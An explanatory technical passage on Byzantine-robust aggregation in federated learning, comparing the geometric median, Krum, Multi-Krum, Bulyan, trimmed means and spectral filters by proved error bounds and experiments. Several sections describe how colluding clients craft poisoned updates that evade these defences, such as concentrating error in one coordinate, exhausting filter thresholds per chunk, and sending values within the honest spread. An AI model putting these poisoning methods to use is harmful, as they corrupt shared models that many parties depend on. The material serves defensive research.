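The geometric median does not have to be one of the vectors it summarizes. For the honest updates (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which is also their mean. Krum would have to pick one of the three updates.

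This difference also explains a theorem in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* that Krum gives no bounded approximation of the geometric median. The proof uses a case in which the malicious clients send nothing, so only one geometric median is possible. The paper measures Krum's error relative to the spread of possible medians, which is zero in this case, so any nonzero error counts as infinite. The theorem doesn't mean that Krum's output can be arbitrarily far from the median.

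Chen, Su and Xu's paper includes a bound on the geometric median's own error. If a share α of the vectors is bad and the rest lie within a distance r of the true gradient, the geometric median lies within

2(1 − α)r / (1 − 2α)

of it. The limit is 2.25r when 10% of the vectors are bad and 6r when 40% are, and it grows without bound as the share approaches one half.

Grouping makes r smaller but α larger. With a single group the rule is the ordinary average, and with n groups it is the geometric median of all clients' updates. Suppose 100 of 6,500 phones are malicious. The server could form 250 groups of 26, and at most 100 of them would contain a malicious phone. Averaging within the groups would reduce the noise about fivefold. If 650 phones are malicious, the server needs more than 1,300 groups, which leaves only four phones in each and reduces the noise only by half. The server again needs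 a value for f, which Chen, Su and Xu suggest estimating from past failures.

There is no general formula for the geometric median, so the server has to approximate it. The approximation's error can grow with the length of the longest vector, so an attacker could increase it by sending a very long one. Chen, Su and Xu therefore discard any group mean longer than a set threshold before computing the median. The total computation is of order nd + fd log³(nN), which for large n is much less than Krum's n²d.

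Xie and colleagues found that the geometric median, like Multi-Krum, trained as well as averaging when nobody attacked. However, the guarantees of Chen, Su and Xu require a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. They also require each group to hold more examples than the model has parameters, by a constant and a logarithmic factor. McMahan and colleagues' smaller digit-recognition network had 199,210 parameters, so MNIST's 60,000 training images would be too few even for one group.

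## What it means to tolerate f malicious clients

The guarantees for different aggregation rules are hard to compare. Chen, Su and Xu bounded the geometric median's error in terms of the spread of the good vectors, Blanchard and colleagues bounded Krum's in terms of the noise in the gradient, and Yin and colleagues bounded the trimmed mean's in terms of the number of examples per client. The teams also made different assumptions about honest clients, which *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* describes as a weakness of the whole field. Researchers have since defined "tolerating f malicious clients" in ways that apply to any rule, but a rule can do well by one definition and badly by another.

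### Keeping the error finite

The oldest definition, the breakdown point, comes from statistics. It is the smallest fraction of bad data that can push an estimator arbitrarily far. David Donoho and Peter Huber set it out for finite samples in 1983. The breakdown point is 1/n for the average of n updates and 1/2 for their coordinate-wise median.

No useful rule can tolerate half or more of the clients being malicious. Suppose ten clients send 0 and ten send a million. If the first ten are honest, the rule should output 0, because all the honest clients agree. If the other ten are honest, it should output a million. The server receives the same updates in both cases, so its output must be off by at least 500,000 in one of them, and the attackers can make this error as large as they like. With 20 clients, a rule can therefore tolerate at most nine attackers.

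Below the breakdown point the error is finite, but it can still be large. If nine of 20 clients send enormous values for one parameter, the median is the average of the two largest honest values. The breakdown point is also little help in choosing a rule, since the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and the version of Krum with an extra neighbour all tolerate nine malicious clients out of 20.

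### Pointing in roughly the right direction

Blanchard and colleagues wanted a guarantee about training steps. Their definition, (α, f)-Byzantine resilience, assumes that honest updates are independent draws from one distribution whose mean is the true gradient g. Here α is an angle, not the malicious share. If F is the rule's output and E[F] its average over the random draws, the rule must satisfy

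E[F] · g ≥ (1 − sin α)‖g‖² > 0

whatever the f Byzantine clients send. The averages of ‖F‖², ‖F‖³ and ‖F‖⁴ must also have bounds that depend only on how large honest updates tend to be.

The inequality means that the average output's component along g is at least 1 − sin α times the length of g, or half that length when α is 30 degrees. The angle comes from the proof for Krum, which shows that E[F] lies within ‖g‖ sin α of g. Any vector that close to g makes an angle of at most α with it. The second condition excludes rules whose output is right on average but varies between huge values in opposite directions.

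Krum meets this definition only while the gradient is sufficiently longer than the noise, so the guarantee can fail near a minimum. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* argues that real training often violates the assumption that the noise vanishes along with the gradient, and that attackers have broken defences that relied on this assumption. The 2017 convergence theorem also gives no upper bound on the number of rounds training takes.

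*AGGREGATHOR* classes most convergence guarantees as weak, because training settles in a final state that attackers may have strongly influenced. El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved a stronger form of resilience for a rule they call multi-Bulyan.

Xie and colleagues extended the definition to faults that affect different clients in different coordinates. Krum fails this version, though it satisfies the original.

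### Staying close to the honest mean

Later definitions don't use probability. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* defines a rule as (f, λ)-resilient if, for every set of n − f clients, the distance between the rule's output and the mean of their updates is at most λ times the diameter of those updates. The condition has to hold for every such set because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. A researcher can check this condition from the rule's formula, without knowing the data or the stage of training.

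If all honest clients send the same vector, the diameter of the honest vectors is zero, so the rule must output that vector. Some plausible defences fail this test. For example, comparative gradient elimination averages the n − f shortest updates. When 16 honest clients send 1 and four attackers send 0, it averages the four zeros with twelve of the ones and outputs 0.75 instead of 1.

The diameter depends only on the two honest updates furthest apart, so one unusual client can loosen the guarantee considerably. *Fixing by Mixing* replaced it with the variance. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for every set S of n − f clients,

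‖F − ū‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖uᵢ − ū‖² over the clients in S)

where ū is the mean of the updates in S.

The median of the seven updates 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 10 and 10 is 1.2. If two malicious clients sent the tens, the honest updates have a mean of 1.12 and a variance of 0.054, so the median's squared error is 0.0064, or 0.12 times the variance. But the tens might come from honest clients with unusual data, and the malicious clients might have sent 0.8 and 1.0. The honest mean would then be 4.76 and the variance 18.3, so the squared error would be 12.7, or 0.69 times the variance. Because κ must bound this ratio whichever clients are malicious, it must be at least 0.69 for the median when two of seven clients are malicious.

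A rule that satisfies this definition for one κ also satisfies it for every larger κ, and the published values were whatever each proof yielded. In February 2026, *Byzantine Machine Learning* gave each rule a single value, the robustness coefficient κ*, defined as the smallest κ that satisfies the definition. A single example gives a lower bound on κ*, but an upper bound requires a proof that covers every case.

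### A limit for every rule

The earlier lower bound on the coefficient, b / (n − f − b), applies to a server that prepares for b attackers when there are f. If b equals f, it becomes

f / (n − 2f)

*Fixing by Mixing* proves this case with a simple example. Suppose 16 of 20 clients send 0 and four send 1. If the four are malicious, the honest clients all agree and the rule must output 0. If instead the four are honest and four of the clients sending 0 are malicious, the honest mean is 0.25 and the variance is 0.1875. The rule receives the same inputs, so it still outputs 0, and its squared error is 0.0625, one third of the variance. With 20 clients and four attackers, every rule's coefficient is therefore at least 0.33.

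With 20 clients, the limit is 0.06 for one attacker, 2 for eight and 4.5 for nine. Nine attackers are tolerable by the breakdown point alone, but even the best possible rule may then have a squared error 4.5 times the variance among honest clients.

### Krum and Multi-Krum with 20 clients

Formulas and examples in *Fixing by Mixing* and *Byzantine Machine Learning* imply bounds on the coefficients of several rules for n = 20 and f = 4.

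| Rule | Coefficient at least | Coefficient at most |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean (b = 4) | 0.33 | 2.7 |
| Multi-Krum, 16 updates selected | 1.33 | 4.4 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 1.29 | 7.1 |
| Krum | 1.29 | 7.8 |

Krum's lower bound comes from an example in which the honest clients disagree. Nine of them send 1 and seven send 0, and the four attackers also send 0. Krum picks from the larger group and outputs 0, although the honest mean is 0.56. Both medians also output 0, so the same bound applies to them.

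Attackers can make Multi-Krum discard an honest minority. Twelve honest clients send 0 and four send −1, while four attackers send a value just below 1. Because that value is slightly closer to 0 than −1 is, Multi-Krum averages the zeros with the four false values and drops the −1s. Its output is almost 0.25, while the honest mean is −0.25.

The upper bounds follow from two facts about Krum's scores. If each score is divided by n − f, the selected updates have an average score of at most twice the honest variance, because the average squared distance between two honest updates is twice their variance. An update with a low score must also lie near the honest mean, since at least n − 2f of the n − f updates nearest to it, counting itself, are honest. Together these facts limit the coefficient to

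(1 + √2)² × (n − f) / (n − 2f)

for Krum and for Multi-Krum with any number m of selected updates up to n − f. A second argument uses the fact that at most f of the selected updates can be false. With 20 clients and four attackers, it improves on the first bound once m reaches 10, and at m = 16 it gives 4.4.

The 2022 bound on Multi-Krum's error uses the diameter of the updates. The squared diameter of n − f updates is at most 2(n − f) times their variance, so the 2022 bound implies a coefficient of at most 9.3 in this case. The 2026 proof roughly halves that coefficient.

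These bounds don't establish that Multi-Krum is more robust than Krum. Krum's coefficient could be as low as 1.29 and Multi-Krum's as high as 4.4, and the two ranges overlap for every n and f. Multi-Krum's upper bound is also loose when there are few attackers. With f = 0 and m = n, Multi-Krum is the plain average, whose coefficient is 0, but the upper bound is 1.

### From one round to a trained model

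Suppose the gradient of the honest clients' average loss changes by at most L times the distance the model moves, and the server uses a learning rate of 1/L. If e is the difference between the rule's output and the honest gradient, one round changes the loss by at most

(‖e‖² − ‖honest gradient‖²) / 2L

The loss therefore falls whenever the gradient is longer than the error. If the variance of the honest clients' gradients never exceeds G², a rule with coefficient κ has a squared error of at most κG². Since the loss cannot fall forever, the squared gradient must eventually drop to about κG².

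*Fixing by Mixing* makes this precise. After T rounds, the server keeps the model at which the rule's output was shortest. The squared honest gradient at that model is at most

4κG² + 4L × (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / T

The constants are larger than in the rough argument because the server does not have access to the honest gradient and has to choose based on the rule's output.

More rounds shrink the second term but not the first. With four attackers among 20 clients, the upper bound on the gradient norm is about 4.2G for Multi-Krum and about 5.6G for Krum.

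Some error of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a model has one parameter, and each client's loss is half the squared distance between the parameter and the value that best fits its data. That value is 0 for 16 clients and 1 for the other four. If the four are attackers, the best model for the honest clients is 0. If the four are honest and four of the other 16 are attackers, the best model is 0.25. The server receives the same updates in both cases, however long it trains. In general, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of (f/n)G².

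The trimmed mean reaches this order as long as the share of malicious clients stays clearly below one half. Krum and the two medians don't, because their coefficients stay above a fixed constant even when only one of thousands of clients is malicious.

In the one-parameter example, a small gradient means the model is close to the best one, but this isn't necessarily true for a neural network.

The theorem also assumes that clients compute gradients from all their examples. With random batches, attackers can hide in the noise as well. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* reduces the noise by having each client send a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

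new momentum = β × old momentum + (1 − β) × new gradient

With β = 0.99, the noise variance eventually falls to about 1/200 of a single gradient's. The honest vectors then lie closer together, which reduces how far attackers can shift the aggregate. If all honest clients sample from the same distribution, and β and the learning rate are chosen suitably, the remaining error vanishes as the number of rounds grows, for any minority of attackers. This removes the 2017 requirement that noise vanish near a minimum. When clients hold different data, however, momentum averages away the noise but not the differences measured by G.

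### Proved bounds and measured accuracy

Critics can object that these worst-case constants do not show which rule works best in practice, and *Fixing by Mixing* itself has good evidence for this. The paper reports experiments that trained models on MNIST with 17 clients, four of them malicious, where the honest clients held very different data. The experiments covered five attacks, with and without nearest neighbour mixing, a step in which the server first replaces each update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself. The table lists each rule's lowest accuracy across the attacks beside the upper bound from the paper's formulas.

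| Rule | Bound | Lowest accuracy | Bound with mixing | Lowest accuracy with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8.7 | 10% | 23.8 | 70% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 8.3 | 19% | 23.0 | 75% |
| Geometric median | 8.3 | 58% | 23.0 | 75% |
| Trimmed mean | 3.9 | 27% | 11.9 | 79% |

The trimmed mean's bound is less than half the geometric median's, yet the trimmed mean did worse under four of the five attacks. When attackers mislabelled their data, the trimmed mean reached 37% and the geometric median reached 94%. Mixing roughly tripled every bound but greatly improved every rule's worst result.

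These are upper bounds, so the true coefficients may rank the rules differently. The bounds with mixing shrink as attackers become rarer. With four attackers among 100 clients, mixing lowers the geometric median's bound from 4.4 to 1.8.

*Fixing by Mixing* also argues for judging a rule by its worst result, because a rule can resist one attack and fail against another. Without mixing, the geometric median reached 92% under one attack but only 58% under another. With mixing, it reached 81% and 86% under the same two attacks. This is a good reason to test many attacks, but the worst results don't support the ranking either, since the geometric median beat the trimmed mean on those too. A sixth attack might reverse that order, and only a proved bound covers untried attacks.

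Tighter bounds would show how much of the mismatch comes from loose proofs. *Byzantine Machine Learning* leaves open the problem of the coefficients of the geometric median, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median. Even exact values might not predict ordinary performance, because the updates that produce the worst case may never occur in training. *Fixing by Mixing* suggests an average-case analysis to explain why mixing helps the trimmed mean so much, even though its coefficient already has the best possible order.

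## How the error grows with the number of parameters

The robustness coefficient is a rule's squared error divided by the total variance of the honest updates across all d parameters. Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) point out in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that the coefficient therefore doesn't show how the error depends on the size of the model. A rule can have a nearly optimal coefficient and still make an error that grows in proportion to √d.

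### Small errors in a million coordinates

The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a rule is off by e in each of d coordinates, the whole vector is off by √d × e, or 1,000e for a model with a million parameters.

Let σ² be the largest variance of the honest updates along any direction, so no single parameter has a variance above σ². Suppose for each parameter, one client in ten sends 3.16σ and the others send 0. The median is 0, and so is a trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom tenth of the values.

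Whether 0 is a good answer depends on who sent the large values. If everyone is honest and a different random tenth of the clients sent the large value for each parameter, the honest mean is 0.316σ in every coordinate, so with a million parameters the output is off by 316σ. If the same tenth of the clients sent all the large values, they may be malicious, in which case the honest mean is 0 and the output is exactly right. A coordinate-wise rule receives the same million lists of numbers in both cases, so its output must be off by at least 158σ in one of them. In general, its error can be of order σ√(εd), where ε = f/n.

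Given enough clients, a rule that compares whole updates can distinguish the two cases. In the first, the variance stays below σ² in every direction, while in the second, a tenth of the clients lie 3,160σ from the others in the same direction. Even the best rule cannot reliably detect modest differences along a single direction, which leaves an error of order σ√ε. For ε = 0.1, this is 0.32σ, compared with 316σ for coordinate-wise rules. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the geometric median does no better than coordinate-wise rules in the worst case.

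If honest updates vary by σ in every direction, a single one typically lies 1,000σ from the true gradient. A coordinate-wise rule with an error of 316σ is off by about a third of that, so it can still be more accurate than picking one honest client's update at random. Averaging 90 honest updates reduces the noise to about 105σ, and reducing it to 0.32σ would take about ten million clients.

Real gradients also vary more in some directions than in others, which narrows the gap between the rules. If the honest gradients differed along only one direction, their total variance would be σ² instead of dσ², and the trimmed mean's error would not grow with d. The honest gradients in the example behind the general limit on the robustness coefficient, f/(n − 2f), differ in this way, which is why a filter can avoid the factor √d without violating the limit.

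### One large error in a single coordinate

Krum and other rules that select updates by distance have a related weakness, because distance doesn't show how a difference is spread across the parameters. Two updates with a million entries that lie 10 apart may differ by 0.01 in every entry or by 10 in just one. Honest gradients usually differ a little in every entry, and El Mhamdi and colleagues showed in 2018 that an attacker can concentrate the same total difference in one parameter.

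Suppose honest updates have d parameters, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. Two honest updates are then about √(2d)·σ apart, since both contain noise. A malicious update that equals the honest mean except for an error of γ in one parameter is about √(dσ² + γ²) from each honest update. This distance is shorter when γ is less than √d·σ. With a million parameters, an attacker can therefore shift one parameter by up to 1,000 standard deviations and still be closer to the honest updates than they are to each other.

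Colluding attackers can move Krum's output further by all sending the same vector. With n = 2f + 3, each score sums the squared distances to the f + 1 nearest neighbours. For a malicious update, f − 1 of these neighbours are copies at distance zero, so its score is about 2(dσ² + γ²), compared with about 2(f + 1)dσ² for an honest one. Krum therefore selects the malicious update until γ reaches about √(fd)·σ, the same order of magnitude that El Mhamdi and colleagues derived. The attackers do not need to see the honest updates, because they can estimate the mean from their own data.

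Measuring distance differently does not solve the problem. If the server measures distance by the largest difference in any one entry, an attacker can shift every entry by a moderate amount at once.

This is consistent with the convergence theorem for Krum, which allows an error proportional to √d·σ. Training still converges, but a neural network's loss has many flat regions, and one badly wrong parameter can push the model into a region where it is useless.

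To test this, El Mhamdi and colleagues trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on the MNIST digits, with 30 honest clients and 27 malicious ones. The attack stopped after 50 rounds, but under Krum and the medoid, the model had still not recovered 950 rounds later. They also trained a network with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 18 of 39 clients attacking throughout, accuracy under Krum was down 33% after 1,000 rounds, and the medoid produced no useful model.

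Brute, which averages the most compact n − f updates, withstood the attack on both data sets, but the comparison somewhat favors it. Brute is so slow that the team tested it with only 11 clients, five of them malicious, and gave the honest clients larger batches, which reduced the noise that could hide an attack.

Almost half the clients were malicious in these tests, but the attack also worked with 9 malicious clients out of 39. At a learning rate of 1, Krum and the medoid again produced ineffective models on MNIST. At a learning rate of 0.2, they resisted the attack but learned too slowly to be useful.

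### Bulyan's two stages

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed Bulyan as a remedy. The server first selects n − 2f updates by running Krum repeatedly, as m-Krum does. For each parameter, it then finds the median of the selected updates' values and averages the n − 4f values nearest to it. An update with one wildly wrong entry may pass Krum, but the server drops that entry in the second step.

Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so at least 2f + 3 updates reach the coordinate-wise stage. This ensures that most of them are honest and that at least three values remain to average. The Bulyan paper also argues that this requirement guarantees Krum the 2f + 3 updates it needs in every run, but only 2f + 1 are left by the last run.

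Because of this requirement, Bulyan tolerates only 24 attackers among 100 clients, while Krum tolerates 48. The example with seven clients and two attackers is too small for Bulyan, which would need 11 clients.

In return, every entry of Bulyan's output stays, on average, within order σ of the honest values for that parameter. (The Bulyan paper writes this as σ/√d because its σ measures the noise in the whole vector. Converting between the two assumes that the noise is spread evenly over the parameters.) Krum allowed a single entry to be off by √d times as much. But errors of order σ in every entry still add up to √d·σ over the whole vector. *Cronus* (Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2019) gives error rates of σε√d for the median, σ√d for Bulyan and σn√d for Krum. Bulyan prevents a large error in any single entry but doesn't limit the sum of many small ones, and later attacks defeated it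 with updates that stay within the honest spread.

When 9 of 39 clients used the attack Bulyan was built for, it learned as if the server had averaged only the honest updates, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without attackers, it lagged behind averaging when the clients used very small batches, but the gap was slight with 24 images per batch on MNIST and 36 on CIFAR-10. Bulyan takes on the order of n²d operations, the same as Krum, if the server keeps the computed distances from one run to the next. Implementations can be far slower. Zhu and colleagues left Bulyan out of a test with 1,000 clients because one round would have taken about 200 hours.

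### Why a shifted mean shows up as variance

Statisticians had known for decades of estimators whose error lacks the factor √d, but could not compute them for long vectors. One is the Tukey median, the point that lies deepest in the data when each point's depth is measured from its shallowest direction. Rousseeuw's minimum volume ellipsoid has the same difficulty. *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) calls this conflict between robustness and computation a long-standing source of consternation.

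*Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) introduced the first efficient methods whose error does not depend on d. At the same conference, Kevin Lai, Anup Rao and Santosh Vempala presented another efficient method, whose error grows very slowly with d.

Removing obvious outliers is not enough. With a million parameters, honest updates lie about 1,000σ from their mean, so a malicious update at the same distance does not stand out. If a tenth of the clients send updates displaced by 1,000σ in the same direction, they shift the mean by 100σ, or ε√d·σ in general. Honest updates vary by only σ along that direction, so the server can distinguish the malicious ones if it finds the direction.

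It can do so because a shift of the mean leaves a trace in the variance. Suppose the malicious updates lie on average a distance D from the honest mean, in some direction. They make up a share ε of the total, so they shift the overall mean by δ = εD. The gap between the two groups adds to the variance along that direction by

ε(1 − ε)D² = (1 − ε)δ²/ε

A shift of 100σ with ε = 0.1 adds 90,000σ². The argument also works in reverse. If no direction has a variance above kσ², the attackers cannot have shifted the mean by more than

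σ√(kε/(1 − ε))

For k = 9 and ε = 0.1 this is exactly σ, however many parameters the model has.

The filter uses this fact. The server computes the mean of the updates and the direction in which they vary most. If the variance in that direction is no larger than honest clients could plausibly produce, the server outputs the mean. Otherwise, it measures how far each update lies from the mean in that direction, removes the most extreme updates or reduces their weight, and starts again. Attackers may have spread their updates over several perpendicular directions, so the server must find a new direction each time.

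One version multiplies each update's weight by 1 − τ/τmax, where τ is the update's squared distance from the mean along the chosen direction and τmax is the largest such value. Suppose the seven updates are the single numbers 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.5, 10 and 10, so there is only one direction. Their mean is 3.66, so τ is about 40 for each update of 10 and between 5 and 8 for the honest updates. This reduces the weight of both 10s to zero and the weights of the honest updates to between 80% and 88% of their previous values. The new weighted mean is 1.13, compared with 1.12 for the honest updates alone.

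The filter also reduces the weight of honest updates, but only slightly. When the variance is far above the honest level, most of the sum of the τ values comes from the malicious updates, so they lose more weight than the honest ones. Losing a few honest updates does little harm, because removing a small share of a set with limited variance cannot move its mean very far.

The PCA detector on the Abilene network looked for the same directions as the filter, but it treated large variation along them as normal, while the filter treats it as a sign of poisoning. The filter's approach is safer, but it requires knowing how much honest clients vary.

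### Federated learning has few clients and many parameters

In 2022, Zhu and colleagues worked out the error of a model trained with filters as aggregation rules. They assume that the loss is strongly convex and that each honest client has N independent examples. The table gives the squared error without constants and logarithms, and σ² now denotes the largest variance of the gradient for a single example.

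| Rule | Squared error |
|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median or trimmed mean | σ²(εd + d²/n)/N |
| Filter, tolerating up to half the clients | σ²(ε + d²/n)/N |
| Filter with a different threshold | σ²(ε + d/n)/N |
| Lower limit for any method | σ²(ε + d/n)/N |

The filter removes the dependence on d from the part of the error that attackers cause. The other part, sampling error, still grows with d even for the best possible method. The version of the filter that reaches the lower limit on error may tolerate fewer attackers. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether an efficient rule can have both the smallest error and the highest breakdown point.

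Federated learning usually has far more parameters than clients, and then the sampling term dominates. Suppose there are 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and a million parameters, and that honest updates vary by σ in every direction. The mean of the honest updates is already about 105σ from the true gradient. Because there are only 90 honest updates, they also appear, by chance, to vary by about 106σ along some direction, so the filter has to tolerate that much variation. Attackers can use this to shift the mean by roughly 34σ. The total error is then about 110σ, compared with about 333σ for a coordinate-wise rule. Filtering reduces the error by a factor of three here, far less than the factor of 1,000 that the bounds give when clients are plentiful.

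Zhu and colleagues tested the rules by training networks on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, with 20 of 100 clients malicious. The filter and a related method called No-Regret, which adjusts the weights more gradually, performed consistently well under every attack. Every other rule failed against at least one attack: Krum and Bulyan with Krum against one designed for Krum, the trimmed mean against two, and the median against one. But the team split each layer of the network into intervals of 1,000 parameters and filtered each interval separately, instead of filtering whole updates.

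### The cost of filtering and the weakness of chunks

The updates were split into pieces to reduce computation. The standard way to find the direction of largest variance starts from the covariance matrix, which has d² entries, and takes on the order of d³ operations. In *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023) estimate that this takes 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. With d³ growth, a million parameters would take almost five years, and the filter may need to repeat the calculation many times in every round.

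Splitting the updates into chunks of 1,000 parameters makes the computation manageable, but the error again grows with √d. The filter limits the error in each chunk to order σ√ε, so the combined error of c = d/1,000 chunks is of order σ√(εc). With a million parameters, there are 1,000 chunks and the error is about 10σ instead of 0.32σ, if the threshold fits every chunk closely.

Implementations set the filter's threshold at about 4.5 to 9 times the expected honest variance, because a filter that allowed no more than the expected variance would keep removing honest clients. Zhu and colleagues also used the same threshold for all chunks. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack, HiDRA, that uses up the whole allowance in every chunk. The malicious updates all shift the mean toward zero as far as possible while keeping the variance below the threshold, so the filter removes nothing.

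With 20 of 100 clients malicious, HiDRA reduced accuracy on MNIST from 94% to 7%. Accuracy fell by 70 percentage points on Fashion-MNIST and 62 on CIFAR-10. Earlier attacks had reduced it by less than 5 points under the same conditions. The filter removed none of the malicious updates, and the error grew with √d almost exactly as the theory predicts. Attackers who saw only their own clients' honest updates still lowered accuracy by 86, 65 and 26 points on the three data sets. On some data, controlling 5% of clients was enough to lower it by more than 70 points.

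Choudhary and colleagues argue that the bottleneck is fundamental. They construct a set of updates for which any rule with an error of order σ√ε could be used to find the direction of largest variance with little extra work, so such a rule cannot be much faster than the best method for finding that direction. The argument is sound, but it doesn't make chunks necessary. They note that approximate methods can find the direction in about n²d operations, far fewer than d³ when there are few clients.

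The saving is possible because a hundred updates can differ from their mean in at most 99 independent directions, so the server can find the direction of largest variance from a 100 × 100 table of inner products between updates. For a million parameters, this takes around 10¹⁰ operations, about as many as Krum. HiDRA therefore exposed a serious flaw in the filters people had built, but a less serious one in filtering itself.

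### Cheaper filters and shorter vectors

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025) introduces RandEigen, a filter that doesn't use chunks. The server multiplies every update by the same random matrix, which compresses a million entries to about 1,400 while preserving the distances between updates to within about 10%. It then finds the direction of largest variance among the compressed vectors and removes updates at random, with a higher probability the further out they lie along that direction. Finally, it averages the original versions of the remaining updates. The running time is close to order nd, not much more than it takes to read the updates. Other methods with nearly linear running time already existed, but Choudhary and colleagues objected that one of them needs a kind of solver for which they knew no efficient version for long vectors,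 and that the analysis of another assumes the server has information about how many directions the attackers have corrupted.

RandEigen also does not use a threshold for the variance of the honest updates. It stops when the largest variance barely changes between passes, when it has removed a fraction 5ε of the updates, or after 2εn passes.

On networks with about 260,000 parameters, RandEigen took around 2.4 seconds per round, while the filter in chunks took more than 30. Under the HiDRA attack, with 20% of clients malicious, RandEigen kept accuracy on MNIST at 93.4%, while the older filter fell to 9.8%. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Accuracy under HiDRA was 92.7% with RandEigen and 43.7% with the older filter. Without an attack, RandEigen lowered accuracy by less than 2 percentage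 points.

HiDRA is a favourable test for RandEigen, however, because it exploits chunks and fixed thresholds, which RandEigen does not use. An attack aimed at RandEigen's stopping rule might be more effective.

The proved guarantee is also much weaker than the experiments suggest. It covers malicious shares below one twelfth and limits the average error to

√20 × (2/ε + 2) × σ

where σ² is the largest variance in the actual sample of honest updates. This does not depend on d, but it grows as attackers become rarer, when it ought to shrink. For ε = 0.05 the limit is 188σ, and for ε = 0.01 it is 903σ. A coordinate-wise rule's error of order σ√(εd) would be about 100σ in the second case, even with a million parameters. The result is close to optimal only if one holds ε fixed and ignores the constant.

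Another way to avoid the factor √d is to send shorter vectors. In Cronus, which Chang and colleagues proposed in 2019, clients send their models' predictions on a public set of unlabelled examples instead of parameters. The server filters the predictions and returns the result, which each client uses to adjust its own model. Each prediction has only one entry per class, so exact filtering takes little computation and needs only a modest number of clients. In tests on four data sets, the most damaging attack reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Clients can also use different kinds of models. However, the method requires suitable public data, and the clients no longer train one shared set of parameters.

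*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the parameters but compares updates in only a few dimensions. It applies principal component analysis to the server's recent outputs, typically the last 50, and keeps between 20 and 100 main directions. Krum then selects updates by their positions along these directions. A further check discards an update if too much of it lies outside them. This check is the residual test of the 2004 network anomaly detector, and it likewise misses attacks along the main directions. On CIFAR-10, with very different data across clients, the method did well against attacks that produced unusual directions. It had little advantage over simpler rules when malicious clients mislabelled their data or kept their updates within the variance of honest ones.

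Research from 2026 still lists dimension among the unsolved problems, though sometimes in a different sense. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *FL-OA* that distances between vectors with many parameters become almost equal. With independent noise and a million parameters, two honest updates lie about 1,414σ apart, give or take only about σ, so the differences Krum uses to choose an update are tiny compared with the distances themselves. Their method compares only the parameters that matter most to the model, and it judges them against an update that an outside organisation computes from its own clean data. It therefore depends on a trusted source, which the rules in this family had tried to avoid.

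## Poisoned updates that look like honest ones

Attackers can hide large errors in long vectors, as the attacks on Krum and on filters applied in chunks showed. But they can bias an aggregation rule even when the model has only one parameter, by sending values that an honest client might have sent.

In the seven-number example, suppose the two malicious clients each send 1.45 instead of 10. The server then receives 0.8, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.45, 1.45 and 1.5. The mean of the five honest values is still 1.12.

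| Rule | Output with two tens | Output with two values of 1.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.66 | 1.21 |
| Median | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Trimmed mean (b = 2) | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| Multi-Krum (5 updates) | 1.12 | 1.30 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.45 |

Krum does worst. The two false values are both 1.45 and lie close to an honest 1.5, so each scores 0.065, lower than the 0.09 for the honest 1.0. Multi-Krum keeps both false values and discards the honest 0.8 and 1.2. The plain average, which the tens had badly distorted, is now closer to the honest mean than any other rule in the table except the median.

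Outlier tests don't detect the two poisoned values of 1.45. By Grubbs' test, the most extreme of the seven values is the honest 0.8, and even that is well within the limit. The poisoned values would also pass a test whose limits came from honest data alone, so this isn't masking, in which bad points distort the test. A server that discarded everything above 1.4 would remove both, but it would also remove the honest 1.5. The remaining four values average 1.025, which is about as far below the honest mean as the average of all seven is above it.

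### The argument and its premises

The server can inspect only the updates, and honest updates differ from one another by about σ. It cannot remove a value within that spread without also removing honest ones, so some bias survives under any aggregation rule.

The server sees only the updates because its designers chose that arrangement. A defence called FLTrust also keeps a small trusted data set on the server, computes a gradient from it, and filters out updates that point in a different direction. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) tested their attack against plain averaging and nine defences, with 20% of clients malicious. On the MNIST digits, one version of the attack lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points under FLTrust and by 12 to 81 points under plain averaging and the other defences. They object to FLTrust because the server in federated learning is not allowed to hold client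 data, though an operator could presumably collect some examples of its own.

Trusted data doesn't always help this much. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Minghong Fang and colleagues gave the server 100 test images and had it discard the updates that most increased the loss on them. This cut a digit classifier's error rate from 23% to 12%, the same as without an attack, when the attack targeted the trimmed mean, but only from 72% to 58% when it targeted Krum. The server can also trust a few clients instead of a data set. *EnCAgg*, by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), assumes that the server can identify at least two honest clients and has it judge the others by them.

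If all honest updates were identical, the server could output the vector that most clients sent, and a malicious minority would have no influence.

The server cannot remove a value within the honest spread if it judges that value alone, but comparing updates can expose malicious clients that work together. Two honest clients are unlikely to both send exactly 1.45, and Zhang and colleagues observe that malicious updates tend to resemble one another more than honest ones do. Colluding clients can obscure this similarity by adding small random differences to their updates, as they did in Fang and colleagues' experiments on Krum.

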